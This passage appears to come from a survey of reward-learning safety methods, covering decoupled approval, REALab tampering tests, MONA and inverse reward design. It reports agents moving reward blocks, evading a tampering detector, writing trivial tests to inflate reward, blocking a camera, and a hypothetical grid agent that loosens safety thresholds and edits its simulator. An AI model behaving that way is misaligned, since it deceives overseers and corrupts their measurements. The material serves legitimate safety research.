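In 2021, Everitt and colleagues made the stronger claim that the counterfactual design avoids the problem of specifying the likelihood. This requires that the agent can learn the causal mechanisms that produce feedback, that those mechanisms are stable, and that the designer has a safe policy.

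The first two conditions can fail when a designer most needs the method. Suppose the agent has accidentally frightened the expert, who now says "rock". To work out what he would have said otherwise, the agent must know how fear changes his answers. It could learn this from seeing him both frightened and calm, or from seeing many similar people in both states. Without such data, it needs an assumption from the designer, which would be one of the entries the designer had hoped to leave out of the feedback model.

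A designer who chooses a safe policy also assumes something about feedback, because the reward model treats the predicted feedback as accurate on the grounds that a safe policy would not have corrupted it. This rules out tampering by the agent, but the feedback can still mislead if it comes from a fool who lives on the left side of the map, or from a user like Alice, who puts off a task she cares about. The designer no longer needs a feedback model for every situation, but still needs one for the situations the safe policy would meet.

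Occasionally the designer can make the hypothetical case happen, so nobody has to model it. In 2017 Armstrong proposed a scheme for question-answering systems that randomly leaves some answers unread and trains the system only on those. If the question is tomorrow's price of a share, an unread prediction cannot move the market, so the system has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. The scheme works only when something other than a reader can score the answer.

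### Corrections that would never have been made

Everitt and colleagues warn that the counterfactual agent may ignore the feedback people actually give. Suppose the safe policy is clumsy and would have brought home three diamonds. The real agent brings home three thousand, which block the front door, and the user tells it to stop. The user would never have said this under the safe policy, so an agent that perfectly predicts the hypothetical feedback concludes that it should carry on.

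Everitt and Hutter had been more hopeful in 2019, expecting real feedback to change the agent's objective as long as its causal model used that feedback to update its predictions. This works when a correction reveals something the user would have said anyway, such as a dislike of rocks. It fails when the user is responding to what the agent has done, and a capable agent will do many things that a deliberately limited one would not.

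Armstrong and colleagues argue that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. They leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

### Judging a room from another room

The five-room example showed how an agent can get stuck when it learns about each place only while it is there. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning to avoid this. In each state s, the agent receives a reading of the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s.

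Several existing methods already provide decoupled feedback. In the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person's choice of action reveals something about the states it leads to. Stories describe events far from where the agent hears them. A supervisor can occasionally evaluate a situation carefully after the fact.

A theorem accompanying the proposal assumes that some states are safe, meaning that every reading the agent receives there is true, and that at most q of the other states give false readings. Under these assumptions, an agent can learn the entire true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state s′, it can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state or from more than 2q different states.

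The proof uses a majority vote. If each of the five rooms has a board that displays values for all five, and at most two boards are false, then a room worth 1 has at least three boards showing 1, whatever its own board shows. With only four boards, two false ones could agree and produce a tie. The agent does not need to know which boards are false, and a single board that it knows to be safe would be enough.

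The Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward could get stuck in the original five rooms, but now its average loss per step falls to zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. Its proof uses random exploration, and the bound on the learning time grows exponentially with the time it takes to cross the environment.

Here the designer supplies a list of safe states and a number q. This is still an assumption about how feedback relates to the true reward, and the agent cannot learn it from data. As with the No Free Lunch theorem, the agent cannot distinguish a world where no board is false from one where every board is false in the same way. But the assumption is much smaller than a table of probabilities, because it limits how many sources can be wrong without describing how they go wrong.

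The assumption behind decoupled feedback is also easier to defend for some kinds of error than for others. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider it natural for faulty sensors, because a short circuit in the shower depends on where the robot is, not on which room it is asking about. They think irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. If one person fills in all five boards, voting won't correct that person's mistakes, because they appear on every board. Tampering can also defeat the method if the agent reaches a state where it hears only stories praising it and the designer has not counted that state in q.

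### Rating an action the agent did not take

A supervisor who judges randomly chosen states may spend most of the time on situations that never come up. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) keep the feedback on the agent's current situation and decouple only the action. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and the supervisor rates the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the rating.

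The rating is the supervisor's approval δ(s, k), which measures how good action k would be in state s, counting all its consequences. Because approval already accounts for future consequences, the agent maximises the approval of each action separately and does not plan ahead for later ratings.

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds a number c to the rating, and that c depends on the state the agent's real action has produced but not on which action the supervisor is rating. The expected training update is then

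E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)],

where ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change the policy to make k likelier. The last term splits into a product because the agent drew a and k independently. Its second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and raising one lowers others. What remains is the update that honest ratings would have produced.

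The form of the corruption matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. An assistant can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button that interferes with the ratings, which deserves 0. If it always asks about the action it has just taken, it sees 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose it asks instead about an action drawn independently of the one it takes, and that it presses the button with probability p.

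| What the button does | Average rating of "work" | Average rating of "press" | Which action training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any rating | 1 + 10p | 10p | Work |
| Replaces any rating with 10 | 1 + 9p | 10p | Work, by a margin that shrinks as p grows |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of "press" | 1 | 10p | Work if p is below 0.1, otherwise press |

Only the button in the top row satisfies the assumption. In the last row, an assistant that starts out pressing the button half the time will learn to press it always, while one that starts at 5% will learn to stop. Uesato and colleagues call actions like pressing this button self-aggrandizing, and concede that such actions make the assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method still works when these actions are rare enough, as in the 5% case. A proposal that persuades the supervisor by its wording would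 also break the assumption, because its effect on the rating depends on the query itself.

### Blocks that hold the reward

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world built for testing such claims. Ordinary simulations send the agent its reward through a channel it cannot touch, but REALab stores feedback in the positions of objects in the world. A typical register consists of two blocks, and the agent reads the distance between them as a number. Moving one block makes the next reading wrong, and moving the other makes all later readings wrong. Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to stand for a human supervisor as well as for computer hardware, with a moved block representing a user whose reports or preferences the agent has changed.

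Uesato and colleagues tested their agents on a task with small apples worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door that is worth 10 and ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
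| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent mostly ignored the apples and carried the blocks around. The agent in the top row had no incentive to move the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental knocks. Much of the improvement comes from approval itself, even without decoupling. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions did not seek out the blocks, but picked them up when they came across them while going after apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining interference with the blocks under policy gradients, the method the equation above describes, and about half of it under Q-learning.

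The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering, and it had caught every case when tested on a separate standard agent. An agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval does not depend on anyone recognising tampering, and the supervisor in these tests did not try to.

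These results come from two training runs per agent, and the rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by about 20. A more important limit is that Uesato and colleagues used a supervisor network trained on the true rewards and assumed accurate approval throughout. Decoupled approval never infers a true reward from ratings, so it has no likelihood that could be misspecified, but it treats the supervisor's ranking of actions as correct. If the supervisor systematically prefers flattering answers, the agent will learn to flatter. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupling may even make accurate ratings harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine the results of actions that nobody takes.

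### Approval without seeing the outcome

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the approval half of the method. It trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so training does not encourage it to set up a trick in one step and benefit from it in another.

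In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. In a small grid where a camera counts the blocks that an agent delivers, ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and score twice, and MONA did not.

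MONA rates the action the agent has taken, so it lacks the protection of an independently drawn query. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has a motive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. They also say that MONA cannot prevent single-step tricks such as sycophancy. In addition, the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand.

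The rule against seeing outcomes is hard to follow strictly. A rater who has watched earlier attempts has learned from how they ended, and a reward model trained on that rater's ratings learns the same. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary training in the camera grid and built several versions of learned approval to start finding where the protection fails. If approval depends only on the outcome, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

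### Keeping to the current reward

An agent can also do without a feedback model by not treating feedback as evidence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes agents that simulate the results of different policies and score them with their current reward function. People can still replace that function, but the agent gains nothing by replacing it itself, because it scores the results of doing so with the current one. The agent must, however, be able to apply the function to simulated states.

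In the expert-and-fool world, an ordinary learner that has just heard "diamond" from the expert visits the fool so that it can earn points for rocks. An agent that optimises its current reward would give those rocks no value, so it would keep trying for diamonds without needing a table of the fool's reliability.

If the agent takes future changes into account, it has a motive to prevent them, which is the motive indifference is meant to remove. It would then avoid the fool, but also an expert who might correct it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a similar method. Before learning from an experience, the agent uses its current value estimate to score the policies it would have with and without that experience, and rejects the experience if including it would lower the score. The method reduced reward hacking in several safety gridworlds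 and in simulated robots. However, it would also reject an honest correction that looked like a loss under the agent's current values, so those values must already be good.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward, like the indifferent agent described earlier, doesn't prepare for them. If the designer first rewards both rocks and diamonds and later only diamonds, the agent will fill the goal area with rocks and then have to clear them out. Whether an agent ignores such changes may depend on its learning algorithm. Everitt and Hutter suggest that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best known choices will follow, may naturally ignore them, whereas methods that learn from the choices the agent actually makes may take them into account.

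An agent that ignores changes to its reward function also has no reason to ask what the user wants. Suppose the current reward function is an even mixture of rocks and diamonds, the truthful expert is available and ten actions remain. The direct learning agent uses one action to ask the expert and expects 0.625 from each of the other nine, or 5.625 in total. The agent that optimises its current reward assigns no value to an answer that would only change its reward function, so it gathers ten rocks, worth 5. If the user wants diamonds, those rocks are useless.

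## Is the feedback model as hard to specify as the reward?

Designers turned to reward learning because they could not write a good reward function. Counterfactual and decoupled designs need a narrower feedback model than the direct learning agent does, but the designer still has to write one. If that is as hard as writing the reward, the designer has gained little. People who disagree about this often mean different things by "hard": how long the description must be, how difficult it is to check, or how much damage a mistake does.

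### Why a model of mistakes may be the hard part

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sets aside all practical obstacles by imagining a computer with unlimited processing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The computer must find any reasonable account of roughly what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and very hard even when the person makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

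The table contains the person's mistakes as well as their wants, so an AI that copies it perfectly will do what the person would have done. To do better, the AI needs a model of the person's mistakes to know which actions to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Alice, for example, put off her tedious task until the last day, and her record fits two explanations. If the delay was a mistake, a good assistant gets her to start earlier, but if she likes working under pressure, it leaves her alone.

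Most error models add random noise to rational choice. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be "reproductive success", which nobody wants an assistant to pursue. Specifying how people fall short of rationally pursuing their goals is therefore unlikely to be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Machine learning doesn't solve the problem either, because it selects models for accuracy, and an accurate model need not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point formally with their planners and rewards, which all predicted the same behaviour.

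Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. The argument also compares the error model with a full model of behaviour, which is more than a reward learner needs. A feedback model has to cover only the feedback the agent uses, which the designer chooses. It is much easier to describe how Alice answers "rocks or diamonds?" than to explain why she delays. This advantage shrinks as the questions get harder. When a resident compares two city plans, the answer depends on guesses about traffic and rents, and the feedback model must describe how those guesses go wrong.

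### Words that must refer to something

Designers who write a reward function by hand rarely get it right the first time. Armstrong and colleagues describe how they usually write a simple proxy, test the agent, notice that it scores in an unintended way, and refine the proxy. An uninfluenceable learner largely rules out this routine, because changing it at run-time would almost certainly make it riggable. The designer therefore has to do at the start the work that would otherwise be spread over many rounds of correction.

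Part of specifying the feedback model is solving the symbol grounding problem, which means connecting a symbol in a program to the thing it stands for. A careless definition of "ask a parent" might accept a forged letter from the mother. A written reward has the same problem, since "gather diamonds" needs a definition that excludes glass. But the feedback model gives the probability of each answer under each candidate reward, so its author must define parents and asking as well as diamonds.

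Everitt and colleagues also conclude that designs that base reward on a hidden variable are harder to specify and need more computation than designs that use the agent's current reward function. The 2019 version suggests why. A reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so the designer can give it to the agent, but the relation between the world and what a camera shows is complex and outside the designer's control. Everitt and Hutter were writing about cameras, but the relation between what people want and what they say is at least as complex.

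In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that some of these definitions may not refer to anything. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear using a mental model of the world. They want the things themselves, not just the impression of them. If a person wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that knows there are no ghosts has nothing to promote. The equivalent in the world of rocks and diamonds is a user who wants lucky stones.

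Wentworth argues that an AI that adopts a person's model of the world will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but if it uses a better model, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. The designer can't remove this dilemma, because the designer doesn't choose how people understand the world. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't help much either, because the actions may not fit their understanding, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's.

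Some concepts do carry over from one model to another. Wentworth expects that even an alien would notice the pattern people call "tree", because examining one tree helps predict others. Lang and Forré's covering belief models, which use the internal representations of a large AI system, depend on a similar hope.

A designer who writes the reward directly, as "1 point per lucky stone", also runs into the pointers problem, so the problem does not show that the feedback model is harder to specify than the reward. Learning from feedback does not avoid the problem either. The candidates for the true reward must still be functions of some variables, and the feedback model must also describe what the person believed about those variables when they answered.

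### Reuse and distrust

However, a designer may be able to reuse a feedback model. Someone who wants diamonds gathered and someone who wants their garden weeded need different reward functions, but the same model of how reliably people answer questions could serve both. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that treats people as planners with limited foresight, who plan a little, act, and plan again. It can infer a person's goal even from actions that fail. The same model can apply to different goals because it describes how people plan, not what they want.

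A feedback model can be reused only to the extent that people make similar errors across tasks, and Shah and colleagues expected those errors to differ. Reuse also copies any mistake in the model into every task that uses it.

The designer can also decline to model a source by giving each of its answers the same probability under every candidate reward, as in the fool's row of the correct table. This doesn't require knowing how the source goes wrong. If the only possible answers are "rock" and "diamond", their probabilities must add up to 1 under each candidate, so if one answer is uninformative, the other must be too. The agent therefore cannot choose to ignore the fool just when he disagrees with it.

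Equal entries also remove the motive to interrogate a user. If the model treats answers under interrogation as worthless, interrogation only wastes time.

Unnecessary distrust makes the agent lose useful data. Suppose the designer wrongly tells the agent to ignore an expert who is right 90% of the time. The agent's probability for rocks stays at 0.5. If another adviser, whom it correctly believes to be right 90% of the time, then says "diamond", that probability falls to 0.1. By contrast, the agent that wrongly trusted the fool three times needed four orders from its user before it changed course.

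### Counting the bits

An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of a feedback model depends on what the designer assumes. Suppose there are 1,000 situations, and the true reward in each is either yes or no. A designer who writes the reward by hand needs 1,000 bits, one for each situation.

A feedback model for this world has to describe how the reported reward in each situation depends on the true one. Each situation has four possible rules: report the truth, report the opposite, always report yes, or always report no. Choosing among them takes 2 bits per situation, so an arbitrary feedback model takes 2,000 bits, twice as many as the reward. If the designer knows that exactly 50 situations are corrupt and only has to list them, the list takes about 282 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 50 situations from 1,000.

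| What the designer writes down | Bits |
|---|---|
| The reward in every situation | 1,000 |
| The reporting rule in every situation | 2,000 |
| Which 50 situations are corrupt | 282 |
| Which 50 are corrupt, and how each goes wrong | 362 |
| Which 500 are corrupt | 995 |

The saving depends on corruption being rare. When half the situations are corrupt, listing them takes almost as many bits as the reward itself.

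The short list also leaves out the rewards in the 50 corrupt situations. People's reports supply the reward in the 950 honest situations, but the agent has to ignore reports from the other 50, so about 10¹⁵ different reward functions (2⁵⁰) agree with everything it can learn. The agent can get the missing rewards from decoupled feedback, which people give in other situations, or the designer can write them by hand, for a total of 332 bits. With enough decoupled feedback, the designer may not need the list at all. In the theorem about rooms that display one another's rewards, a limit on the number of corrupt states was enough, and a number up to 1,000 takes only about 10 bits to specify.

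All these figures assume that the tables have no pattern. Suppose instead that ten yes/no features describe each situation, and that the reward depends on only one of them. There are then only 20 possible reward rules, and choosing one takes just over 4 bits. A feedback rule such as "reports are false whenever the fool is speaking" can be equally short. Either the reward or the feedback model could be shorter, depending on which is more regular.

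De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human wants are more regular than AI researchers tend to assume. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen them near one, because we know that people care about their health. Many of our values are means to more basic ones. Someone who values vaccination probably wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine helps. A few basic values, together with a model of the world, might therefore generate many particular ones.

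Such inferences also depend on the person's beliefs, which a feedback model would have to describe. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for a smoker who wouldn't smoke if they knew the risks.

Other researchers think that the reward is extremely long. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on the information about the true reward that a fixed objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. The bound is

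bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ ε).

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. V is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe, and ε is slightly more than the agent would earn by pursuing an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain about 4 million bits. It needs that many because any particular safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the objective must identify a great many of them.

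This result assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that share a reward. They argue that the bound stays large, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. If each group instead held a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the agent could reach at least one member of a given group 63% of the time. The bound would then fall from 4 million bits to about 6.

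The bound applies to learned objectives too, but people's feedback can supply the bits. A feedback model specifies how the agent should extract what this particular user wants from the data, but contains none of that information itself. It can therefore be much shorter than the reward, as long as corruption is rare or follows a simple pattern and people provide enough honest feedback. A feedback model that had to describe arbitrary corruption everywhere would be longer than the reward.

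### A written reward as evidence

A designer can also write a reward function and tell the agent not to take it literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives it no penalty. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava. The paper's method instead treats the written reward as feedback about the true one.

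The feedback model is the Boltzmann recipe again, with reward functions as the options. If r is the written reward, r* the true one and M the environment the engineer had in mind, then

P(r | r*, M) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of a robot that pursues r in M).

The engineer is therefore likely to write a function that leads to good behaviour in M. If M contains no lava, functions that penalise lava and functions that ignore it lead to the same behaviour there, so her choice between them is not evidence about lava. The method can thus infer where the written reward is uninformative. Because the engineer writes the reward function before the robot acts, the feedback model doesn't need to cover situations the robot has created.

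A robot that maximises expected reward acts on the average of the remaining candidate reward functions, so uncertainty alone doesn't make it careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot sample candidates from its posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The engineer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the maps the robot was later tested on were 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. It usually did so even when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when the engineer defined the reward on the output of a program that classified terrain. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because the program's output was not a weighted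 sum of the sensor readings.

The method needs a correct feedback model M. Suppose a short route across lava is worth 1 if lava is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, and a long route around it is worth 0.5 either way. The robot starts with even odds that lava is harmful, and β is 1. The engineer could write a reward function that penalises lava or one that ignores it, and she writes the one that ignores it.

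| What the robot assumes | P(lava is harmful) | Route it prefers on average |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's maps had no lava (correct) | 0.5 | Around |
| The engineer's maps had lava | About 1 in 23,000 | Across |

In the second row, the robot mistakes her accidental omission for a deliberate choice. A company could cause this error just by adding lava maps to the official test set after she finished.

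Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note other limits. The prior must include something close to the true reward, and it might not. If the robot described terrain by colour values and considered only rewards that were weighted sums of those values, it might have no candidate reward that penalised lava correctly. Their model also assumes that the engineer's errors are roughly random, and they leave systematic errors to future work. The cautious planning also makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They suggest asking the engineer further questions.

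*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the same idea by letting designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combining the functions as separate pieces of evidence. This reduced the burden on designers and improved performance. But if a designer overlooks the same thing in every environment, a method that treats the functions as independent evidence would count that one mistake several times. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the basic method as taking three things as known, namely the written reward, the set of functions the designer chose from, and the behaviour each would produce. This feedback model is short by the field's standards, but the designer still has to supply it.

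### Which is easier to check

A written reward is easier to test than a feedback model in familiar situations. The designer runs the agent, and if it brings home rocks instead of diamonds, the reward function is wrong. When an agent that learns its reward behaves badly, the fault could lie in the prior, the feedback model or the answers themselves, and the behaviour doesn't show which. Comparing the feedback model with the agent's data can't rule out an error in the model, because a wrong model can predict every answer correctly.

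Designers can test parts of a feedback model separately. For example, they could pay volunteers to find one kind of stone, so that the true reward is known, and record how the volunteers answer questions about what they want. An engineer can also confirm that a sensor works without deciding which readings are good. But these tests cover calm volunteers and working sensors, so they provide little evidence about people whom an agent has misled.

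In unfamiliar situations, testing a written reward doesn't work well either. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. An agent can also find new ways to influence people, so a feedback model that has passed every test so far may still be unsafe, just like a written reward.

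### What a mistake costs

A small mistake in a written reward can have serious consequences because a capable agent searches for situations in which the reward is too high. A follow-up essay to *The Pointers Problem* claims that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. It adds that even a perfect model of human judgement would not be enough if an AI used it to pick the options that look best to people, because those may not be the best options.

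A mistake in the feedback model can do more damage than the count of 1,000 situations suggests, because the count treats every situation as unrelated to the others. Under that assumption, if the designer lists a corrupt situation as honest, the agent learns the wrong reward for that situation only. But when a single fact about the user determines the reward everywhere, as with rocks and diamonds, one wrong entry for the fool can give the agent the wrong goal everywhere. Regularities like this make a description shorter, but they also spread its errors.

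The feedback model has one advantage over a written reward, which is that the designer can leave a doubtful entry neutral. When the engineer left lava out, her reward function in effect rated it as harmless. The designer of a feedback model can make distrust the default, so that a forgotten source gets equal entries and the agent learns nothing from it.

However, an agent that learns nothing still acts on its prior. Marklund and colleagues point out that an untrained humanoid robot would just fall over, whereas a superintelligent one pursuing an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world disastrously. Distrusting feedback therefore does little harm only if the agent is also cautious about whatever it hasn't learned. Suppose the robot ignores all feedback about lava and starts with a 4% probability that lava is harmful. The short route is worth 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.56 on average, more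 than the 0.5 for going around, so a robot that maximises its average reward drives across. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, but it also avoids the pot of gold.
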